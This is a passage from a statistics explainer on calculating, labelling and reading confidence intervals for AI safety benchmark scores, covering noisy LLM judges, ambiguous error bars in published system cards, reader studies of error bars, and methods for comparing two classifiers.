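| The same, corrected for the number of clusters | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with an artificial cluster | 91.7% |
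| Hierarchical bootstrap with an artificial cluster | 94.7% |

With about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap did well and the hierarchical bootstrap was wider than necessary. The Wilson interval with both adjustments had coverage close to 95% in either setting, so it is a reasonable default for a benchmark with known clusters. This evidence is limited because Anglin's nested coverage tests used one average rate and one moderate value of ρ, and rewordings of a single attack may be much more alike than that value implies.

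### A grader that makes mistakes

Every interval so far has assumed that each result is recorded correctly. A's test needs correct labels for which prompts are harmful. Tests of chat models also need someone to decide whether each response is harmful, and developers often give that job to another language model, called a judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a judge by its own true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), measured on responses instead of prompts. On average,

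observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 5% of prompts, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones. The measured rate of harmful responses will be about 14%. With 10,000 responses, the Wilson interval around that figure is 13.3% to 14.7%, well above the true 5%. More responses would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. A judge that flagged 80% of harmful responses and no harmless ones would instead underestimate the rate, at about 4%.

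Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here it gives (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80, or 5%. It requires human labels to estimate the judge's error rates, and agreement between judges isn't a substitute. Pan and colleagues had two other models check their automatic grader, which agreed with it on 94.9% and 92.9% of judgments. They point out that this measures only consistency, because all the models could make the same mistakes.

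Estimating the TPR and FPR adds further uncertainty. Suppose people label 10 responses as harmful and 190 as acceptable, and the judge marked 9 of the harmful ones and 19 of the acceptable ones as harmful. Under the normal approximation, the two-sided 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0% to 10.3%. More than 90% of the variance of the estimated true rate comes from estimating the FPR, so having the judge grade more responses would hardly narrow the interval.

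Feng and colleagues build this uncertainty into a one-sided test of whether the true failure rate is below a limit α. They first convert α to the rate that the judge would report, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α. The model passes if the observed rate is lower than α′ by at least z times

√( α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/h + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/a )

where n is the number of responses graded by the judge, and h and a are the numbers of harmful and acceptable responses in the human-labelled set. For a 5% risk of wrongly approving a model, z is 1.645. In the example with α = 10%, α′ is 18% and the pass mark is 14.4%, so the model just passes with 14.0%. An analyst who treated the judge's error rates as exactly known would set the pass mark at 17.4%, which is too lenient.

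Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of wrong approval is at most the chosen level plus a remainder that shrinks as n, h and a grow. This guarantee, which they call finite-sample, is weaker than the Clopper–Pearson guarantee because the remainder can be large when h is only 10. They acknowledge that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for very small labelled sets or rare failures. The proof assumes independent responses, so it doesn't cover a set of reworded attacks. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the test kept wrong approvals to about 5%.

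They also prove when a judge is worth using. For large samples, the judge-based test is more likely to approve a safe model than a test on the human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

where R is the true failure rate. The judge in the example fails this condition, since the left side is 0.64 and the right side is about 2.0. The 200 human labels alone give a Wilson interval of 2.7% to 9.0%, which is narrower than the corrected interval from 10,000 judged responses. With a TPR of 90%, the judge would need an FPR below about 2% to be worth using. When harmful responses are rare, even a small FPR produces more false alarms than true detections.

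Prediction-powered inference instead uses the human labels to correct the judge's average without modelling its two error rates. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, it usually detected safe models more often than their own method did. They accept this disadvantage because their method shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Both corrections fail if the judge makes different mistakes on the test than on the labelled set, or if the human labels are wrong.

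### What the interval refers to

The same data can support several intervals, depending on what we assume would vary if the test were repeated. Suppose A missed three variants of one attack and two of another.

| The interval covers | Unit resampled | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same 100 prompts | Run | 0 if A is deterministic |
| New variants of the same 20 attacks | Variant within each attack | 1.7 points |
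| New attacks of the same kind | Attack | 3.4 points |

Anglin similarly asks, for texts by different people, whether anyone will use the classifier on people outside the original data. A developer who wants to know whether A can handle fresh wordings of 20 known attacks can use the standard error of 1.7 points. An operator who expects attackers to invent new methods needs a standard error of at least 3.4 points, which still covers only attacks similar to those in the test.

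The label should therefore include the unit resampled, whether the interval covers new prompts, new attacks or new runs, and, if a judge graded the results, whether the interval allows for the judge's errors. For A, assuming ρ is 0.5, the label could be "95 of 100 harmful prompts detected (20 attacks, five variants each); two-sided 95% Wilson interval for new attacks, based on 33 effective trials, 81.9% to 98.8%."

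## Labelling errors in published safety results

A correctly calculated interval can still mislead if its label is wrong or missing. The examples below assume that classifier A's 100 prompts are independent and its 95 detections are accurate, so the label is the only source of error.

### Six errors, applied to classifier A

Labelling a standard error as a 95% interval makes a classifier's detection rate look more precisely measured than it is. A's standard error is 2.2 points, so the mislabelled interval runs from 92.8% to 97.2%. If A's true rate is 95%, a range of one standard error either side of the measured rate contains it in only 61% of tests. An operator who needs a detection rate of at least 92% would accept A based on this label, although A's Wilson interval starts at 88.8%.

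Readers have to guess what an undefined ± means. Suppose a table prints "95% (± 2.2%)" for A's detection rate. A reader who takes 2.2 as half the width of a 95% interval will think the developer ran about 380 prompts, nearly four times the real number. The percent sign is also ambiguous, since it could mean 2.2 percentage points or 2.2% of the printed rate. For the detection rate, these are nearly the same, at 2.2 and 2.1 points. If the same ± 2.2% were printed beside A's miss rate of 5%, the second reading would give an uncertainty of only 0.1 points.

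An analyst can also produce a 90% interval by accident, by combining A's two one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bounds, 89.8% and 98.0%. If the analyst labels the result a "95% interval", A's lower limit is reported as 89.8% instead of the correct 88.7%, and A wrongly appears to meet a requirement that the lower limit be at least 89%.

The opposite mistake is to call the lower end of the two-sided interval, 88.7%, a "95% lower bound" when it is a 97.5% lower bound. This makes A look slightly worse. A cautious buyer may not mind, but a rival with the same score and a correctly labelled bound would appear 1.1 points better.

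A single ± also misplaces the interval when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. A's Wilson interval extends 6.2 points below the observed rate and 2.8 points above it. A developer with room for only one number in a table may halve the interval's width and print "95% ± 4.5%". That range starts at 90.5%, which is 1.7 points above the Wilson lower limit, and none of the standard methods produces it.

The Wald interval is symmetric, but it can extend above 100%. According to Bowyer and colleagues, this happens when the observed miss rate is below 1/(1 + n/z²). In a test of 14 or more prompts, one, two or three misses always meet this condition.

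The last error is reporting a rate without the number of trials. A rate of 95% could come from 20 prompts, which gives a Wilson interval 23 points wide, or from 1,000 prompts, which gives an interval less than 3 points wide.

### Working back from the printed numbers

A reader who has the count, the number of trials and the two printed ends can often work out what an interval really is.

1. Multiply the printed rate by the number of trials. The product should be close to a whole number. If it isn't, the rate may be an average over groups, or the paper may have used a different denominator.
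2. Check whether the interval is centred on the observed rate. Wald intervals and standard errors are. Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals reach further towards 50%.
3. Calculate the candidates at both 90% and 95%, along with one standard error either side.
4. Round each candidate as the paper does and discard those that don't match.
5. Compare what is left with the label.

For A, the candidates are as follows.

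| Method | Two-sided 95% | Two-sided 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 90.7% to 99.3% | 91.4% to 98.6% |
| Wilson | 88.8% to 97.8% | 90.1% to 97.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 88.7% to 98.4% | 89.8% to 98.0% |
| Jeffreys | 89.4% to 98.1% | 90.4% to 97.7% |

One standard error either side of the estimate gives a range of 92.8% to 97.2%. All nine ranges differ when rounded to one decimal place, so a range of 89.8% to 98.0% labelled a "95% interval" can only be the 90% Clopper–Pearson interval.

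Rounding to whole percentages loses some of this information. The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals all become 89% to 98% at the 95% level and 90% to 98% at the 90% level, so the reader can still identify the level but not which of the three methods was used. The Wald interval rounds to 91% to 99% at both levels, so the reader cannot tell which level was used.

SciPy can calculate the candidate Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals. Bowyer and colleagues print code for this with the confidence level and method arguments in the wrong order, but SciPy rejects the call with an error, so the mistake can't produce a wrong interval unnoticed.

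Their paper also shows why it helps to print the multiplier. A 92.5% interval leaves 3.75% beyond each end, so the subscript on the multiplier's symbol should be 0.0375. The paper prints 0.0125 instead, though it correctly gives the multiplier as 1.78. A reader who trusted the subscript would use 2.24 and get a 97.5% interval, and the Wald half-width for A would be 4.9 points instead of 3.9. The error doesn't affect the paper's results, and readers can find it by checking the subscript against the multiplier.

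If a paper gives a rate and a ± but no number of trials, the Wald formula can be turned round:

n ≈ p̂(1 − p̂) × (m/h)²

Here h is the printed ± as a fraction, and m is 1 for a standard error or 1.96 for a 95% interval. For "95% ± 2.2 points", the formula gives about 98 prompts with m = 1 and 377 with m = 1.96. The reader needs other evidence to choose between these test sizes.

Readers can sometimes work out a minimum number of trials from the pass rate itself. A rate of 99.98%, for example, requires at least 4,000 pass-or-fail trials, because a single failure in a smaller test would give a rate that rounds to 99.97% or lower.

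### A label that fits two methods

Recalculating published limits may also fail to show which method produced them. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, Metere (2026) tested security software that blocks dangerous actions by AI agents. The software blocked none of the harmless messages in the main test. The paper names the Wilson method, prints its formula with the two-sided multiplier, and gives an upper limit on the false positive rate for each of three test sizes. The third limit is a projection for a larger test that Metere did not run.

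| Harmless messages, none blocked | Printed upper limit | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.0370 | 0.0362 |
| 10,000 | 3.84 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.84 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.69 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.84 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.69 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first limit fits Clopper–Pearson if Metere rounded it, or Wilson if Metere cut off the extra digits. The second fits only Wilson. The third fits only Clopper–Pearson, or the 3.7/n shortcut for it, because the Wilson figure would be 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ whether rounded or cut off. At least one limit therefore seems to be labelled with the wrong method. The two methods differ by less than 0.1 percentage points for 100 messages, which is too little to matter here.

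Metere calls 3.84 × 10⁻⁴ the "Wilson 95% upper bound", but it is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. The exact one-sided 95% bound for 10,000 messages is 3.00 × 10⁻⁴. The label therefore overstates by 28% how often the software might block harmless messages, which makes Metere's own product look worse.

The number of trials probably has a larger effect in the other direction. Metere generated the messages from templates with "hundreds of combinatorial variants" per category, so 10,000 draws must include many repeats, which add no information if the filter is deterministic. If the harmless messages had, say, 500 distinct forms, the exact two-sided upper limit would be 0.74%, about 20 times the printed figure. Recalculating the limit from the printed count can't reveal this, because the recalculation uses the same number of trials.

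### The ± in Anthropic's system cards

With each new model, the AI developer Anthropic publishes a system card, a document that includes safety test results. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 gives the share of harmful requests that this model and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, each handled harmlessly. Results are given with and without "extended thinking", a mode in which the model reasons for longer before answering. Every rate has a ±, but neither the tables nor their captions define it. A definition may be in the earlier Claude 4 card, which the addendum cites for its methods, but most readers of a table won't open a second document to find it.

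The tables don't give the number of requests either. Turning the Wald formula round gives the following.

| Model and mode | Printed rate | Responses if ± is a 95% half-width | Responses if ± is one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, standard | 98.45% (± 0.46%) | 2,770 | 720 |
| Opus 4.1, extended | 99.06% (± 0.36%) | 2,760 | 720 |
| Opus 4, standard | 96.88% (± 0.65%) | 2,750 | 720 |
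| Opus 4, extended | 97.67% (± 0.56%) | 2,790 | 730 |

Within each reading, the implied test size is almost the same in all four rows, so the ± clearly comes from the Wald formula or something close to it. But the rows fit both readings equally well, and one reading implies that Anthropic had nearly four times as much evidence as the other does.

For Opus 4.1, the ± on the overall rate is 0.29 points, which is what the formula gives if the results in the two modes are unrelated. If both modes received the same requests, their failures would tend to coincide and the ± should be larger, up to 0.41 points. The tables don't show whether the requests were the same.

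The addendum's ± figures for refusals of harmless requests are harder to explain, because all six are larger than the rates themselves, which makes the lower ends of the intervals negative. The lowest rate, for Opus 4 with extended thinking, is 0.01% (± 0.07%), which would put the true rate between −0.06% and 0.08%.

These numbers can't be ordinary standard errors or 95% Wald half-widths. For k refusals in n responses, the standard error is the refusal rate p̂ multiplied by √((1 − p̂)/k), so it is always smaller than the rate if there is at least one refusal. The 95% Wald half-width is 1.96 times the standard error, so it is always less than 1.96 times the rate. Even allowing for rounding, an error of 0.07% is at least 4.3 times a rate of 0.01%, which is too large for either.

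Anthropic may have averaged several runs of each prompt and then used the number of prompts as n in the binomial formula. A rate of 0.01% with an n of 784 gives a margin of ±0.07%, but it corresponds to 0.08 refusals. This is a guess, which readers could confirm only with the counts.

Later cards print results the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) does not define the ± in the captions of its tables on harmful requests and child safety. In child-safety conversations on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 99% (± 2%) of cases, so the printed range ends at 101%. For Claude Fable 5, the refusal rate on harmless child-safety prompts there is 0.12% (± 0.15%), so the range starts at −0.03%.

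In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.98% (± 0.05%) of harmful child-safety requests on claude.ai. Even allowing for rounding, the ± is at least 1.8 times the 0.02% failure rate. That is too large for an ordinary standard error, but it fits a 95% Wald half-width with one failure in about 4,000 to 4,350 responses. The ± in these cards is therefore probably a 95% half-width. This would match the 2025 addendum, where Anthropic labels the error bars on several charts as 95% confidence intervals.

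On that reading, the formula gives very different sample sizes for two results in the Fable 5.1 card's main table of harmful requests. The model's harmless response rate is 99.53% (± 0.08%) on claude.ai, which implies about 28,000 responses, and 94.67% (± 0.73%) through the API, the interface for software developers, which implies only about 3,600. With 28,000 responses, the API margin would be ± 0.26 points instead of 0.73. Anthropic may have run a smaller test through the API, calculated the ± differently or misprinted it.

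Perfect scores have no ±. The September card reports 100% for Fable 5.1 on child-safety conversations on claude.ai, in the same column as 98% (± 2%) for Fable 5. The missing ± is consistent with the Wald formula, which gives zero width here, but it makes the better score look certain. Through the API, Fable 5.1 scored 84% (± 6%), which implies roughly 140 conversations if the ± is a 95% half-width. If the claude.ai test was the same size, the exact two-sided 95% interval for its failure rate would run from 0% to 2.6%.

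The undefined ± also makes "margin of error" ambiguous in the text. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's results in these conversations as "within the margin of error" of recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses the phrase for a slight decline on election integrity, with no confidence level next to it. A change of 3 points from A's score would be within a margin of 4.3 points but outside one of 2.2. A comparison also needs the margin for the difference between two rates, which a later section covers.

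None of this suggests that the scores are wrong. Readers can check them this closely only because Anthropic prints a ± for most of these rates, which many developers don't. If it also printed the counts and a one-sentence definition of the ±, nearly all of the inference above would be unnecessary.

### How common the errors are

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) writes that he had noticed more error bars in AI developers' posts over the previous month. He reports that almost all of them showed standard errors and that most had no clear label.

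His examples cover several of the errors above. The data company Scale AI printed averages with an unexplained ±, which it described only as a "range" on its full leaderboard. The research group Epoch AI labelled its error bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system with a ± for the standard error, which is correct but useful only to readers who know what a standard error is.

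Arawjo also quotes a caption from Anthropic: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." He points out that this could describe a standard error or a confidence interval of any level. Read literally, "within problems" means that Anthropic kept the problems fixed and resampled only the repeated attempts at each one. The error bars would then reflect variation between runs on the same problems, but not the uncertainty from which problems were chosen.

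The only report Arawjo had seen with 95% intervals as error bars was from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Anthropic's 2025 addendum also labels its charts as showing 95% intervals, and the arithmetic above suggests that the ± in Anthropic's system cards is usually not a standard error. Arawjo collected what appeared in his social media feed, so his examples show that unlabelled standard errors are easy to find, but not how common they are.

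Arawjo cites one count, from a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which ran any statistical tests. This count doesn't measure labelling errors, since a paper can label an interval correctly without running a test, or run a test and still mislabel its error bars. It does suggest that most benchmark papers report no formal measure of uncertainty, so missing labels are probably more common than wrong ones.

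Neither figure covers confusion between one-sided bounds and two-sided intervals. Metere's "upper bound" is one example. Another is in the audit of jailbreak defences by Pratap and colleagues, which described the same limit as one-sided and gave it a two-sided significance level. In both papers, the number was more conservative than its label implied. Two cases are far too few to show that such errors are usually conservative, and a developer close to a pass mark has an incentive to err the other way.

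### Wording that avoids the errors

For an interval, one sentence can hold everything a reader needs:

"Classifier A detected 95 of 100 harmful prompts (95%; two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, 88.7% to 98.4%)."

The phrase "two-sided" may look redundant, but it tells readers that the 95% applies to the pair of limits together.

A bound needs its direction, and a note that the developer chose it in advance:

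"Classifier A detected 95 of 100 harmful prompts. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its detection rate is 89.8%. The test plan specified a lower bound before testing began."

Authors should print a one-sided bound as a single number, because "89.8% to 100%" looks like a two-sided interval. They should also avoid the phrase "95% confidence limit", which can mean either a one-sided bound or one end of a two-sided interval.

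A standard error is fine in a table if the label names it and gives the units, as in "95.0%, standard error 2.2 percentage points, 100 prompts." For charts, Arawjo recommends using 95% intervals by default and labelling every set of error bars. A suitable caption would be "Error bars show two-sided 95% Wilson intervals, each based on 100 prompts."

When a table has no room for two limits, the author can print the distance from the estimate to each limit, as in "95% (−6.2, +2.8 points)". A single ± is acceptable for rates far from 0% and 100%, with a note such as "± is half the width of a two-sided 95% Wald interval, in percentage points; 2,000 prompts per row." Rows with perfect scores need an interval from another method, which the note should name. For 140 conversations without a failure, the entry could be "0 of 140 failed; two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, 0% to 2.6%."

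## What readers conclude from error bars

The harm from the labelling errors in the previous section depends on whether readers notice what the label says an error bar stands for, and whether they use that information correctly. Researchers have tested both in experiments, mostly with averages from invented studies.

### Whether the label changes the reading

In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to adjust a figure on a website. The figure showed two averages with error bars, which were either 95% intervals or standard errors. Participants were asked to adjust it until the two averages were just significantly different, at p < 0.05, and 473 people gave usable responses.

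R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012) reports that, on average, respondents put the means too far apart with 95% intervals, at a distance that corresponds to p = 0.009. With standard error bars, they put them too close together, at p = 0.109. Respondents from all three disciplines did equally badly.

These figures give a rough idea of how much the label mattered. A half-bar is the distance from an average to one end of its bar. Under the normal approximation, with bars of equal length, two averages are just significantly different when they are 1.4 half-bars apart for 95% intervals and 2.8 half-bars apart for standard errors. The respondents placed them about 1.9 and 2.3 half-bars apart. Using the label correctly would have added 1.4 half-bars for standard errors, but the respondents added 0.4, so on average the label had a little over a quarter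 of the effect it should have had.

That average could mean about a quarter of respondents used the label properly and the rest ignored it, or that everyone adjusted slightly. Both placements are close to 2 half-bars, the distance at which the bars just touch, so many respondents may have treated touching bars as the borderline whatever the bars stood for.

The respondents were volunteers, and they judged statistical significance instead of making a practical decision. Still, published researchers probably know more about error bars than most people who read a safety report. Belia and colleagues also found that respondents overlooked whether the two averages came from the same participants, which matters for classifiers A and B because they were evaluated on the same test.

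### Whether readers understand a 95% interval

Other studies put the label in the question itself, so nobody could miss it. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, surveyed psychology students and researchers in the Netherlands. The Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* gives the sample as 442 first-year students, 34 master's students and 118 researchers. Participants read that a professor had reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, then judged six statements about it, all of them false by the strict definition. One of the statements was that the true average had a 95% probability of being inside that range.

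First-year students accepted 3.51 of the six on average, master's students 3.24 and researchers 3.45. The researchers did about as badly as students who had not yet studied statistical inference.

Miller and Ulrich (2015) criticised the test, suggesting that respondents may have read the statements differently from how the researchers intended. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) stood by their claim in a reply, *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, and Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) repeated it at a conference on teaching statistics.

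García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argued that the survey's design may have produced the result, since respondents had to answer every item and every item was false. They repeated the survey in Madrid with 313 first-year and 158 master's students, and added two statements they considered true. Master's students could also mark the answers they would have preferred to leave blank.

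The Research's *hypothesis testing and confidence interval Misinterpretations among Psychology researchers and students*, a self-published review, reports that students accepted even more of the false statements than in the Netherlands, an average of 3.87 for first-years and 3.78 for master's students. No student got all eight statements right. Of the 144 master's students who completed the second step, only 15 said all their answers were informed. But students who called an answer informed were more likely to accept the statement, whether it was true or false, so removing the guesses would not have improved the scores.

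The criticism is partly right. If students with no training accept more than half of the statements, a similar score among researchers may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with plausible sentences. But the replication makes it hard to believe that most respondents understood the interval and merely read the statements generously. The pattern also appears in more than one country. In four such surveys combined, 97% of the 1,683 participants accepted at least one false statement.

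How much this matters for benchmark results is less clear. *Why Figures with Error Bars Should Replace p Values* (Fidler and Loftus, 2009) argues that thinking a particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value does little damage, as long as the data are the only source of information. Classifier A's results support this, because its Wilson interval matches a flat-prior Bayesian interval, for which that reading is correct, to one decimal place. Mistaking a standard error for a 95% interval is more serious, since it roughly halves the apparent uncertainty.

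### How the drawing changes the judgement

Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, ran three experiments with 240 members of the public, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant judged 36 charts presented as election polls, snowfall forecasts or investment returns. The charts were of four kinds:

- a bar chart with a 95% error bar
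- a box plot with a box for the 50% interval and whiskers for the 95% interval
- a gradient plot, which is solid within the 95% interval and fades out beyond it
- a violin plot, which is widest at the average and narrows as values become less likely

In one experiment, 96 people saw a single average and a red dot marking a possible outcome, and judged whether the real outcome would be higher or lower than the dot. The sensible answer is whichever side of the dot the average is on. Another 96 people compared two averages, predicted which would win and by how much, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

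| Chart | Sensible answers, one average | Confidence, two averages | Predicted lead (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar with error bar | 83.2% | 5.21 | 1.65 |
| Box plot, 50% and 95% | 87.4% | 5.02 | 1.54 |
| Gradient plot | 88.5% | 5.07 | 1.54 |
| Violin plot | 89.2% | 5.02 | 1.43 |

People who saw bar charts also thought that values inside the bar were more likely than values the same distance above it. Even when the difference between the averages was not significant, they were more confident than the other participants (4.42 against 4.15). These gaps are small, and Correll and Gleicher say their practical effect is hard to determine because nothing depended on the answers.

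The remaining experiment, with 48 people, found a larger effect. Everyone saw a bar chart with the margin of error written underneath, and half also saw it drawn as an error bar. People who saw the error bar gave the sensible answer 91.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for those who saw only the text. The text-only group was nevertheless more confident, at 5.4 against 4.9. A developer who draws plain bars and gives the ± only in a caption may therefore be expecting too much of readers.

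In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) studied a different confusion, between uncertainty about an average and variation among individual results. They asked 2,351 people to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder further wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a better boulder that raised the chance of winning from 50% to 57%. Some saw 95% confidence intervals for the average slide, and others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover individual slides and are far wider.

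Among the 1,743 participants who passed an attention check, those who saw confidence intervals with a matching caption offered an average of 80 Ice Dollars for the better boulder and put their chance of winning at 86%. Those who saw prediction intervals offered 50 and estimated 67%. The boulder was worth 17.5 to someone who cared only about expected winnings. When the caption explained both kinds of interval, the average offers were closer, at 72 and 54. Participants evidently used the caption, but the type of interval shown still affected their offers.

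A second experiment, with 1,830 people after the same check, added two displays. People offered an average of 88 when they saw confidence intervals on the usual close-up axis, and 70 when the same intervals were on an axis wide enough to show individual slides. The average offer was 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with an animation of individual slides.

Hofman and colleagues tested only laypeople, on a task that depended on individual outcomes. They suspect that standard error bars, which are shorter, would mislead readers even more than 95% intervals, but they didn't test this. Prediction intervals for single outcomes would be useless for classifier A, because it either catches a prompt or misses it. The result for the axis is easier to apply to A and B, which look much further apart on a chart that runs from 80% to 100% than on one that starts at zero.

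### What a wrong label probably does

None of these experiments gave readers a false label, so we have to infer the effect of one. Suppose a chart shows A and B with standard error bars. A's bar runs from 92.8% to 97.2% and B's from 84.8% to 91.2%, so there is a gap of 1.6 points between them.

A careless reader who looks only for a gap between the bars will conclude that A is better, whatever the label. A careful reader who sees the correct label will know that standard error bars need a gap of nearly one standard error to indicate a significant difference between independent results. The gap here is smaller than either classifier's standard error, so this reader will not conclude that A is better. If the bars are wrongly labelled as 95% intervals, the same reader will conclude that A is better, because a gap between 95% intervals does indicate a significant difference.

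By this reasoning, correcting labels mainly helps readers who already pay attention to them. Judging by Belia's respondents, these readers may be few, but they probably include the people who matter most. For example, a regulator who compares a printed lower limit with a required detection rate relies entirely on the label being correct.

The experiments also did not test the problems specific to safety benchmarks. None used AI results, detection rates close to 100%, or intervals that extend further on one side than the other, and none had readers interpret a one-sided limit. A 2020 survey in China, described in The Research, labelled its interval "95% (bilateral)", meaning two-sided. Every respondent saw that wording, so the survey can't show whether it made a difference.

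### How good the evidence is for each remedy

The findings of Belia and colleagues indirectly support Arawjo's recommendation to replace standard errors with 95% intervals. Their respondents misjudged both kinds of bar, demanding too much evidence of a difference when shown 95% intervals and too little when shown standard errors. Demanding too much is the safer mistake when a developer claims that a new classifier beats the old one. It is less safe when the new classifier is worse, because readers may dismiss a real decline as noise.

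Fidler and Loftus made a separate comparison, between confidence intervals and significance tests, and found evidence in favour of intervals. They showed 79 environmental science students results from studies that were too small to detect an important effect reliably. When the results were presented as a written test report, 39% of the students wrongly took them as evidence of no effect, compared with 16% when they were presented as a picture with confidence intervals. In a second experiment with 55 students, the figures were 44% and 18%. Only the intervals were presented as pictures, so some of the benefit may come from the picture itself.

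Correll and Gleicher recommend gradient or violin plots over bar charts, but their experiments did not include a plain dot with an error bar, so the improvement may come from removing the bar alone. Their gradients were also symmetric around the average, so the same design would extend past 100% for A. A developer could instead build the gradient from Wilson intervals at many confidence levels, though no participants in these studies saw such a chart.

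The box plot with 50% and 95% intervals is the only design tested that shows more than one confidence level, and its test has the same weakness. It did better than the bar chart on some measures, but it also had no bar, so the second level may not explain the difference. Correll and Gleicher themselves thought box plots unsuitable, because readers expect them to show the spread of the data. A dot with a thick line for one level and a thin line for the other would avoid that problem. For A, the thick line would cover the 50% Wilson interval, 93.3% to 96.3%, and the thin line would cover the 95% interval, 88.8% to 97.8%.

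Showing two levels would also let careful readers check the label. A 95% interval is about three times as wide as a 50% interval, while a range of one standard error either side is only about one and a half times as wide. If the inner line correctly showed the 50% interval, an outer line that was labelled 95% but showed one standard error would therefore look too short.

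## Comparing two classifiers

Classifier A detected 95 of 100 harmful prompts and classifier B detected 88. Their two-sided 95% Wilson intervals, 88.8% to 97.8% for A and 80.2% to 93.0% for B, overlap by more than 4 percentage points, but the two classifiers' standard error bars don't overlap. As the previous section showed, a reader who mistakes those bars for 95% intervals will conclude that A is better.

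Correct labels would prevent that mistake, but even with correct labels, checking whether the two intervals overlap is a poor way to compare classifiers. It is better to compute an interval or run a test for the difference between the two proportions. The right method depends on whether both classifiers were run on the same prompts.

### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose two classifiers were tested on separate prompts and their observed rates have the same standard error, s. The difference between the rates has a variance of s² + s², so the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, or about 1.41s. The difference is significant at the two-sided 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77s. Error bars of one standard error stop overlapping when the difference exceeds 2s, which is below that threshold, but 95% intervals overlap until it exceeds 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s.

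| Difference in observed rates | Standard error bars | 95% intervals | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2s | Overlap | Overlap | Above 0.16 |
| 2s to 2.77s | Separate | Overlap | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| 2.77s to 3.92s | Separate | Overlap | 0.006 to 0.05 |
| More than 3.92s | Separate | Separate | Below 0.006 |

The middle two rows look identical on a chart, although only one of them is significant. If two classifiers are equally good, their standard error bars will not overlap in about 16% of tests, while their 95% intervals will not overlap in only 0.6%. Waiting for 95% intervals to separate is therefore very cautious, and it takes twice as many prompts as a proper test to establish a given difference.

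When the standard errors differ, the difference between two classifiers is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²), and their confidence intervals stop overlapping if it exceeds 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂). For A and B, these thresholds are 7.7 and 10.6 points, and the standard error bars stop overlapping at 5.4 points. The observed difference of 7 points is between 5.4 and 7.7, so A and B fall in the second row of the table.

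One known workaround is to draw narrower intervals that stop overlapping approximately when the difference becomes significant at the 5% level. If the standard errors are equal, each bar must extend 1.39 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which corresponds to a confidence level of about 83%, usually rounded to 84%. The 84% Wilson intervals are 91.0% to 97.3% for A and 82.7% to 91.8% for B. They overlap slightly, correctly indicating that the difference is not significant at the 5% level if the classifiers were tested on separate prompts.

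If one standard error is three times the other, the level has to be about 88% rather than 84%. The 84% level is also wrong for classifiers tested on the same prompts, and it doesn't account for comparisons among many classifiers. Because the level is unusual, many readers will mistake it for 95%, so an interval for the difference is a safer choice.

### Separate prompts: Newcombe's interval

Suppose first that A and B had been tested on separate sets of 100 prompts. The simplest interval for the difference is the Wald interval, 7 ± 1.96 × 3.9 points, or −0.7 to 14.7. It has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a single rate, because it estimates the standard error from the observed scores. *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026) shows that it is too short on average, which lowers its coverage.

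Robert Newcombe's 1998 interval instead combines the Wilson limits of the two classifiers. Write L and U for the lower and upper Wilson limits:

lower end = (p̂_A − p̂_B) − √( (p̂_A − L_A)² + (U_B − p̂_B)² )

upper end = (p̂_A − p̂_B) + √( (U_A − p̂_A)² + (p̂_B − L_B)² )

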